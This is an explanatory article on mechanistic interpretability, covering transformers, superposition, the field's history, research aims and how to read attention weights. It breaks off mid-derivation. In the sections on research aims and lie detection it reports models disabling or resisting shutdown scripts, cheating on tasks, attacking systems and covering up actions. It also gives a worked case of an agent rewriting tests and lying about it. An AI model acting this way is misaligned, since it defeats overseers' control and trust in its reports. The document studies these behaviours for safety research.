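# Mechanistic interpretability: its aims, its main methods and how it relates to ordinary machine learning

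## What is inside a trained network, and how the field began

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, people study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers through many rounds of multiplication and addition. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the input represents text and the output is a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next.

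A researcher with a copy of the network can read each of those numbers exactly, repeat any calculation, and change any value to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body. But the researcher does not understand the network, because nobody designed the calculation. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training determines the rest.

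Researchers look inside networks as well as testing them because two networks can give the same outputs on a test but compute them in very different ways. One may rely on a pattern that holds everywhere, and the other on a shortcut that breaks on new inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that testing behaviour alone cannot tell the two apart until something fails.

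### Weights, activations and training

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. A neuron with two inputs might multiply the first by 3 and the second by −1, add 1, and pass on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Inputs of 0.5 and 2 give 0.5, and inputs of 0.5 and 3 give 0. The multipliers and the added 1 are weights, or parameters, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The results, 0.5 and 0, are activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular input. A large language model has billions of weights and produces a new set of activations for every text.

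Training starts from random weights. The network processes some text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. A formula called the loss turns this into a penalty, which is large if the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the penalty would change if each weight changed a little. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this process an enormous number of times, and nobody writes down how to do the task at any point.

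A network can also lower its penalty by memorising the training examples, so developers measure its performance on held-out test data, which was not used in training. A good score is evidence that the network has learned some regularity that carries over to new examples, but the score alone doesn't show which regularity.

### One pass through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The easiest way to understand one is to follow a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" through it.

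Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table learned during training gives each token its own vector, a list of numbers that may have thousands of entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every later part of the network reads from and adds to.

Then come the layers, often dozens of them, one after another. Each consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP, for multilayer perceptron). If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

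h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The plus signs matter a great deal. The blocks only ever add to the stream, so the vector at the end equals the starting vector plus everything that every block contributed along the way. That is why a researcher can ask how much one particular block contributed to a result. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each block reads it. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues note, this comes close to a simple reweighting of the contributions.)

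Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head uses its own weights to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. To update the position of "is", a head compares the query there with the key at each position so far by taking their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. After some scaling, the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1. For example, with two positions and scaled scores of 2 and 0, the shares would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The head averages the values, weighted by these shares, multiplies the result by another weight matrix, and adds it to the stream at "is". So a head that gives "Dallas" a large share copies information about Dallas to the end of the sentence.

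The feed-forward block works on each position separately, and it holds the neurons:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ contains one neuron's incoming weights, and each column of W₂ contains one neuron's outgoing weights, the vector that the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. The function σ is nonlinear. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the neuron above. Attention tends to route and combine information, while feed-forward blocks tend to transform it and often retrieve facts. Newer models vary both kinds of block but keep the same basic structure.

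After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, separate software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

For the Dallas prompt, a capable model gives "Austin" the highest score, but it could get there in at least two ways. The network might derive Texas from Dallas, and then Austin from Texas. Or Dallas and Austin might have appeared together so often in the training text that the network learned a direct link between them that doesn't involve Texas. The output is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the model represents "Texas" as an intermediate step. Researchers have traced this kind of prompt through a working model, using tools that need some explaining first.

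### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents. A represented "Texas" would be an example. The term has proved hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has found that people have not. The third, which the paper tentatively adopts while admitting that it is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that a feature's activation must both predict the presence of some concept and affect what the model does about it.

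Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the entries of an activation vector. Suppose the feature for Texas has the direction W. The network represents how strongly the feature is present by adding a larger or smaller multiple of W to its activations, and a later layer can recover the amount by taking a dot product with W. When several features are present, their contributions add up to x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ and so on. A well-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers have also found representations that they cannot describe well this way, and Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

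A network would be easier to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. There is some reason to expect this in a feed-forward block, because σ acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons' directions special. There is no such reason in the residual stream, because we could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would do the same thing in different coordinates.

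Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one at a time.

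The connections matter because features on their own explain little. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, Olah and colleagues found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector's incoming weights favour windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car neuron.

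### Three features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues used the term "superposition" for this spreading. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons, or more generally dimensions, by using overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case can be drawn in two dimensions.

Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre, pointing at 3, 11 and 7 o'clock, and let them stand for features A, B and C. As pairs of numbers they are:

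- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We store features by adding their arrows, which gives a single pair of numbers. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of that pair with the feature's arrow and replace a negative result with zero. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. This −0.5 is interference, the effect of one stored feature on the read-out of another.

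| Features present | Stored pair | Raw read-out for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is active. When two are active, each reads back at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and no later layer could distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. Both coordinates are also polysemantic. The second is positive for B and negative for C, and the first changes with all three features.

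Whether the trade is worth making depends on the nonlinearity and on how often features coincide. Elhage and colleagues split the loss of a small linear model into two parts, which for equally important features come to

Σ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over every ordered pair of different features. The first part is the cost of failing to represent features, and the second is the cost of interference. Giving A and B an axis each and dropping C costs 1. The three arrows cost nothing in the first part but 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 in the second, so a linear model does better to drop C. Now add the ReLU. When one feature is present at full strength, every bit of interference in the clock-face arrangement is negative, the ReLU removes it, and the cost falls to zero.

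Features that share space interfere with each other when they are present together, so sharing works well only if the features are rare. If each of three features is independently present in 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any feature contain two or more. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained such models. When five features of differing importance were always present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

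This evidence shows that superposition can happen, but not that large language models rely on it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons fit the hypothesis but do not prove it. Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, a result Barez and colleagues cite. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, and some evidence from 2026 counts against it.

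### Where the field came from

The ideas behind mechanistic interpretability are much older than its name. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn distributed representations, in which many units together represent a concept. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman plotted how the internal state of a small language network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. By 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks and brackets.

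From about 2016, language researchers began using probes, small supervised models trained to predict a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), this research community grew quickly, with its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and its own track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020. Researchers were already debating correlation and causation, and whether single neurons were the right thing to study, and those debates continue.

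In image research, "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. These maps were under growing criticism, and Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set his group's work apart from them. *Zoom In*, the first in a series of articles on circuits from researchers at OpenAI, made three claims: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. *Zoom In* called all three claims speculative and conceded that its evidence for the third was anecdotal. It modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

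Several of those researchers moved to Anthropic, where they published "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" in 2021. That paper introduced the additive view of the residual stream and the common comparison of interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable code. Follow-up work on induction heads gave an example of this kind of reverse engineering. Given "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because one attention head records, at each token, which token came before it, and another head uses that record to find what followed "A" last time.

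This approach had been new in computer vision, but much of it was not new in language research. Yonatan Belinkov complained that one much-discussed paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, and others joked that probing was being reinvented. Until mid-2023, the newcomers posted mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, where many academics never saw their work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, worry about existential risk from AI is much of what set the newcomers apart. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) therefore oversimplifies when it describes the two camps as sharing one goal, AI safety.

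The camps have since grown closer, partly through shared workshops and partly because students and funders liked the new label. Bibliographic counts still miss much of the research because it appears on blogs or does not use the term "mechanistic interpretability". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched one large database for that term together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning".

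### What counts as "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it uncovers causal mechanisms inside the network that help turn input into output. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts. The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work, and the broad cultural sense covers all of AI interpretability, particularly for language models.

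A linguist who trained a probe to find parts of speech in 2017, and did nothing further, would be doing mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical and broad cultural senses, but not in the other two. People have applied the term even more oddly in practice. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, counted activation patching (copying activations from one run of a network into another) as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

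Others have tried to define the field more formally. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide it into the study of what a network represents and the study of what operations it performs on those representations. For the Dallas prompt, the first covers whether the network represents "Texas" at all, and the second covers what it does with that representation. Barez and colleagues require that the research deal with a model's internals and make causal claims backed by interventions. On their view, the linguist's probe becomes mechanistic once somebody changes the activations along the direction it found and checks what happens to the output. This seems the most useful definition, since it depends on the evidence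 and not on who did the research.

The most demanding definition is that of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for whom an explanation has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means concerning the network itself rather than the larger system around it. Why "Austin" got the highest logit is a model-level question, but a chatbot's reply of "Austin" may also depend on the software that picks tokens, the instructions in its prompt, or a web search.

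In philosophy of science, an explanation is *ontic* if it refers to things that really exist. If an ontic explanation mentions a "Texas" feature, something in the activations must correspond to that feature. A rule of thumb that helps people predict the model but corresponds to nothing inside it is not ontic.

*Causal-mechanistic* means that the explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, which for Ayonrinde and Jaburi means leaving no unexplained gaps. It is not enough to show that a neuron's activity correlates with the answer, to label a component as being "for" geography, or to derive the behaviour from a general law about networks. Read strictly, the definition describes a goal for the field more than its existing work. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss a similar end-to-end requirement and observe that it would exclude most early work in the field. Even the account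 of induction heads would fail, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern in the first place.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe an explanation as *falsifiable* if it yields testable predictions. Olah and colleagues had already given the field a version of this test when they argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Edits to activations can also test an explanation. If the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, replacing its internal "Texas" with "California" should push the answer towards Sacramento.

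## Choosing the question and the test of success

Whether the Sacramento test is enough depends on what the investigator wants to know. It would explain much of how the model answered the Dallas prompt, but little about how the model handles geography in general. Someone who only wants to stop a chatbot from getting state capitals wrong may not need to know about a "Texas" feature. Researchers have at least four different aims, and each calls for different evidence.

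### What investigators want

The most demanding aim is a complete account of a network's algorithm. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes this as fully understanding how neural networks work. With such an account, researchers could replace parts of the network with their own descriptions of those parts without reducing its performance. Nobody has come close with a large model. A well-known 2022 attempt covered one skill of the small model GPT-2, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads but did not try to explain the feed-forward blocks.

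Other investigators want to answer a single question about a model's behaviour. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers wanted to know whether the model was recognising tests without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this. The researchers found them without a full account of the model, using a tool that translates activations into text, and supported the findings with independent methods.

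A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons needs a tool for monitoring or changing its model, but it doesn't have to understand how the model works. The test is how often the tool works, what it costs, and whether it beats the baseline, the simplest method that could do the same job. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) includes such tools by defining the two words in the field's name separately. "Mechanistic" means using a model's internals, and "interpretability" means understanding or explaining behaviour. A monitor that reads activations can therefore be mechanistic without explaining anything, while explaining a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning is interpretability but not mechanistic. The DeepMind team used to require both but now works on anything that meets either definition, and it concedes that this is no longer mechanistic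 interpretability in the usual sense.

The fourth aim is scientific knowledge of what networks learn and how. In a project supervised by the DeepMind team, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model gains from being trained to reason at length before answering. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model backtracked fairly well by itself. This suggested that the training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, rather than how. To test this idea, the researchers let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack. If this hybrid had done no better than the base model, that would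 have counted against the idea, but it recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The aim also determines which comparisons a researcher has to make. A researcher who proposes a new detector needs to test it against simpler ones. The hybrid model was used to test an explanation, so it mattered that the explanation led to a prediction that was not obvious beforehand.

At the edges of the field, some researchers study how mechanisms form by comparing copies of a network saved at different points in training. Others trace a behaviour back to training data, for example by estimating how an output would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight.

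Barez and colleagues divide the field differently, into six research orientations. Two of these, pragmatic interpretability and ambitious interpretability, are the two sides of the dispute described below. Developmental interpretability seeks a mathematical theory of how abilities emerge during training. "Interpretability across time" would use knowledge of training to predict bad behaviour early and prevent it. There is some evidence that this can work, since one group found that activations measured before further training predicted how well the model behaved afterwards.

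The remaining two orientations are methods that could serve any of the four aims. In introspective interpretability, the model explains itself. Barez and colleagues think this is useful for suggesting hypotheses but warn that a model's own report cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. Automated interpretability uses software, often another language model, to do the researcher's work. Researchers can then examine far more of a network, but a systematic mistake by the explaining model can affect every explanation it writes.

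### Starting from the network or from a concept

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches to understanding a network. In one, the researcher decomposes the network into parts, describes what each part does, and validates the descriptions. For the Dallas prompt, this could mean splitting the activations into thousands of candidate features without deciding in advance what they should represent. Suppose one of them is active on mentions of Houston, the Alamo and the Dallas Cowboys. The researcher describes it as "Texas", then checks whether it is active on new texts about Texas and inactive on other texts, and whether suppressing it changes the answer.

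The validation step matters because a description can easily fit the examples that inspired it and nothing else. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, 2025) describes a study of the early language model BERT in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. When they switched to a different set of texts, the neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence, which did not fit the pattern.

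On the other route, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for it in the network. For Texas, they would collect texts that involve Texas and similar texts that don't, find a direction in the activations that separates the two sets, and check whether the model uses that direction. This is usually quicker, but it only finds what the researcher thought to look for. If the model had a single feature for Texas and Oklahoma together, the researcher might get good results with a "Texas" direction and never discover that the model groups the two states.

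The DeepMind team came to a similar view from its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are models trained to rebuild activations from a long list of candidate features. The team found SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando made one such unexpected discovery while studying why models make up facts. They found features that were active on the names of people and things the model had learned about. They could make the model invent an answer or reply that it didn't know by adding these features to the activations or removing them. A researcher taking the concept route would have had to guess that such features existed.

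### Why two laboratories changed course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Nanda had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

Disappointment was part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The error was never zero, and nobody could say how much was acceptable or how much a small improvement mattered. The team learned more from trying the method on practical tasks, where some of its predictions were wrong. The team also ran into self-repair. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part was doing.

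Models had also changed. By 2025 they were showing behaviour that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested and cheating on tasks. Researchers now had real examples to study, but the behaviour took place over long stretches of reasoning and many uses of outside software, where most existing techniques struggle.

The team now asks each project to have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) go well. The proxy task is one that researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. If the North Star is finding hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task could be to train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether researchers who haven't been told the goal can find it. The team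 judges a proxy task by whether success on it would persuade researchers that they had got closer to the North Star. Exploratory projects can start without a proxy task, but the team tries to see signs of progress within two weeks.

It also recommends trying the simplest method first, including methods that don't use the model's internals. The team's own example is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through a list of maths problems. From the outside, this looked like an AI trying to stay switched on. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini complied every time. They stopped there, since more elaborate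 methods would have been expensive and there was little left to explain. (The explanation may not carry over to other models. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.)

A year later, Anthropic's team also moved away from fully explaining networks and towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning, which settled the Gemini case with so little effort, may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading the written reasoning, the simplest method, will fail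 more often, and researchers will more often need methods that read activations.

The other main reason is a run of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability. The team still does some basic science.

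The two teams work somewhat differently. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey prefers to explore freely and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind's researchers accept that this has worked very well for Lindsey's group, but point out that the group has good judgement and early access to new models, so almost anything it looks at may be interesting. Most researchers have neither advantage to the same degree.

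The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a more basic objection to proxy tasks. Interpretability methods require a lot of resources, and if researchers keep only those that beat simpler methods on some score, they will end up with methods that raise the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a fair criticism of projects that measure only a detector's accuracy. It applies less to the shutdown study, where the researchers formed an explanation and tested a prediction from it. DeepMind's advice allows both kinds of project, so how well the objection applies to work that follows it depends largely on which kind researchers choose.

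### The case for full understanding, and the case against

Gao has two reasons for still aiming for full understanding. The first is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but this takes many attempts and can mislead. A debugger shows what is happening inside the program, and often reveals that the programmer was wrong about things they had never thought to question. Gao expects a mechanistic account to help in the same way when different explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well, as they would if the model were hiding its aims.

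The second reason is that future systems will probably be very different from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. One commenter on Gao's post adds that developers who use a warning signal to correct a model may teach it to hide the signal, and that a deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem.

Gao also thinks progress towards full understanding can be measured. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values predicted from their written explanations, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones, on which Gao reports clear improvement. His group can now explain behaviours about as complex as the "Mary and John" task with roughly half a dozen neurons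 and attention channels, whereas a single attention head in the 2022 circuit had 64 channels. But the group trained new models specially to have simple circuits, and has not yet shown that the approach works on existing models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability is mistaken as a project. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and people can only work with a vastly shorter explanation. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study through large-scale patterns rather than by following each molecule.

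This is a strong argument against expecting a short account of an entire model, but few researchers are looking for one. Nobody can keep all the code of an operating system in mind, but engineers regularly find out why it crashed. Similarly, a short, correct explanation of why a model answered "Austin" is possible even if there is no short explanation of everything else it can do. Complexity doesn't rule out mechanisms either. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend that AI researchers borrow strategies from the life sciences, where researchers have long found mechanisms in complicated systems.

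The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and is a particular problem for Gao. Understanding the circuits a model normally uses isn't enough to be sure that it will never deceive anyone. Another commenter on Gao's post argues that you would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer, which means dealing with all of its detail after all. Gao's debugger could be extremely useful without offering that kind of guarantee.

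Hendrycks and Hiscott also claim that the practical returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Chris Potts lists several counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. For instance, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That is a practical return, but it made models more capable and not obviously safer, and Hendrycks and Hiscott care most about safety. Their preferred approach, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to control a model. It would count as part of the field by DeepMind's looser standard. They object much more to building up explanations from small parts than to studying what happens inside a model.

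Some newer results make the small parts look more manageable. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described superposition as the obstacle researchers had to overcome before they could do much else. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, had seemed interpretable. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after some ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data. His working hypothesis is that this holds for neural networks in general.

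Cammarata's company, Goodfire, has published related results on language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If most neurons can be understood directly, researchers may not need to do much of the work of decomposing a network. They would still have to explain how huge numbers of neurons work together. A small average increase in loss can also hide a large change in rare situations, so the figure doesn't resolve the worry about them.

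DeepMind's researchers suspect that networks contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. That would fit Goodfire's results and the field's failure to explain any large model completely. For now it seems sensible for most researchers to work on questions they can answer with partial understanding, and for some to keep trying for fuller understanding, because Gao is right that nobody can predict when a poorly understood fix will fail.

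### Turning "is this model honest?" into a test

The question "is this model honest?" is too vague to answer with any method. A model may say something false because it has its facts wrong, because it has lost track of what it did, or because it has the right information and says the opposite. It is reasonable to call only the last a lie.

The DeepMind team suggests looking for lies in situations that arise naturally, such as asking a model whether it faked its tests. Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent a series of programming tasks and tells it to make all the tests pass. Sometimes the agent fails to fix the program and rewrites a test so that it always passes. The researcher then asks whether it altered any tests and compares the answer with a log of every change. If the agent falsely denies it, the researcher checks whether it had lost track by going back to the moment before the question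 and asking instead for a list of all the files it changed. If the list includes the test file, the agent had the information, and its denial counts as a lie.

This replaces the vague question with a measurable one, how often the agent lies after altering a test. Measuring that doesn't require interpretability, but interpretability could help where there is no log to check. The test is then whether a detector that reads the agent's activations can tell lies from truthful answers better than a language model that reads the agent's written reasoning and answer. The comparison should use programming projects that played no part in building the detector.

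The researcher should decide what counts as failure before running the test. Suppose the test has 100 lies and 900 truthful answers, with a limit of nine false alarms. In 40 of the lies, the agent's written reasoning includes a plan to lie, and the language model catches only those 40. The detector is worth having only if it catches a good number of the other 60, so the researcher might require at least 30. A detector that catches the 40 easy lies and 5 of the others would fail, even though it catches more lies than the language model. DeepMind's researchers warn that a detector that only picks up explicit admissions can get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception.

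The detector might also respond to the subject of cheating rather than to lying, so the 900 truthful answers should include many in which the agent admits that it altered a test. A detector that reacts to any mention of altered tests will then quickly reach its limit of nine false alarms.

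## Reading the weights

A detector that reads activations can be tested only on the texts someone chooses to run through the model. Weights are the same for every text, so a researcher who understood them could in principle predict what the network would do on inputs nobody has tried. In practice, weights show what a component can do, but finding out how much of that the network uses usually takes data.

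### Two tables for each attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries (Q), keys (K), values (V) and output (O). Their individual entries mean very little, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the matrices are much easier to read when multiplied in pairs.

Suppose the head at "is" compares its query with the key at "Dallas". If x and y are the residual streams at those two positions, the score is the dot product of Qx and Ky, which in matrix notation is xᵀQᵀKy. So Q and K only ever affect the score through their product. In the first layer, and leaving position aside, x and y are just the vectors that the embedding table E gives to the two tokens. That makes

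EᵀQᵀKE

a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "is" and "Dallas" is the score, before scaling, with which this head attends from "is" to "Dallas".

Whatever the head copies from "Dallas" passes through V and O into the stream, and the final matrix, U, turns the stream into logits. So

UOVE

is another table of the same size. It shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these tables the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

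With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarize them. To find heads that copy, they compute the eigenvalues of UOVE. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a mixture of tokens whose proportions it leaves unchanged. If "cat" raises "cat" by 2 and "dog" raises "dog" by 2, both eigenvalues are 2. If each raises the other instead, the matrix turns "cat minus dog" into twice "dog minus cat", so one eigenvalue is −2. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore suggest copying, although they would also be positive for a head in which "cat" raises "dog" a little as well as raising "cat".

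Even a perfect table is incomplete, because after softmax the share of attention that "Dallas" gets also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the text. In later layers, the stream also contains what earlier layers have added, so the head reads more than the token vectors in E. Chris Olah returns to this problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), where he treats the token vectors as stand-ins for the simple features of very early layers. He thinks this works best in small models.

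### How induction heads work

The two tables are enough to explain induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, a model given the text "Ms Okafor called. An hour later, Ms" can predict "Okafor" even if the name never appeared in its training data. This example assumes that "Okafor" is a single token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Okafor" it adds a vector to the stream that means "the previous token was Ms".
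2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ms" gives a high score to any position whose stream contains that vector, so it attends to "Okafor".
3. The induction head's OV table is a copying table, so attending to "Okafor" raises the logit of "Okafor".

A researcher can check the second step without running the model. With O′ and V′ taken from the previous-token head and Q and K from the induction head, the product EᵀQᵀKO′V′E gives, for each pair of tokens, the score between the first token and a position that follows the second. Large positive numbers down its diagonal mean that each token scores highly with positions that follow the same token, as "Ms" does with positions that follow "Ms".

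The derivation also explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but not in their one-layer models. With a single layer, the key at "Okafor" contains no information about the token before it. Their models had no feed-forward blocks and at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 already had 96 layers.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to read an entire network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts from 0 at 113. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump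 grokking.

The algorithm they found works like a clock face, which can be checked by hand with modulus 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. This matches ordinary modular addition, since 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

A network doesn't have angles to add, but it can store each number as a cosine and a sine. With w = 2π/7, the number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). School trigonometry then gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

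cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.62

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.78

To score a candidate answer c, the network computes

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

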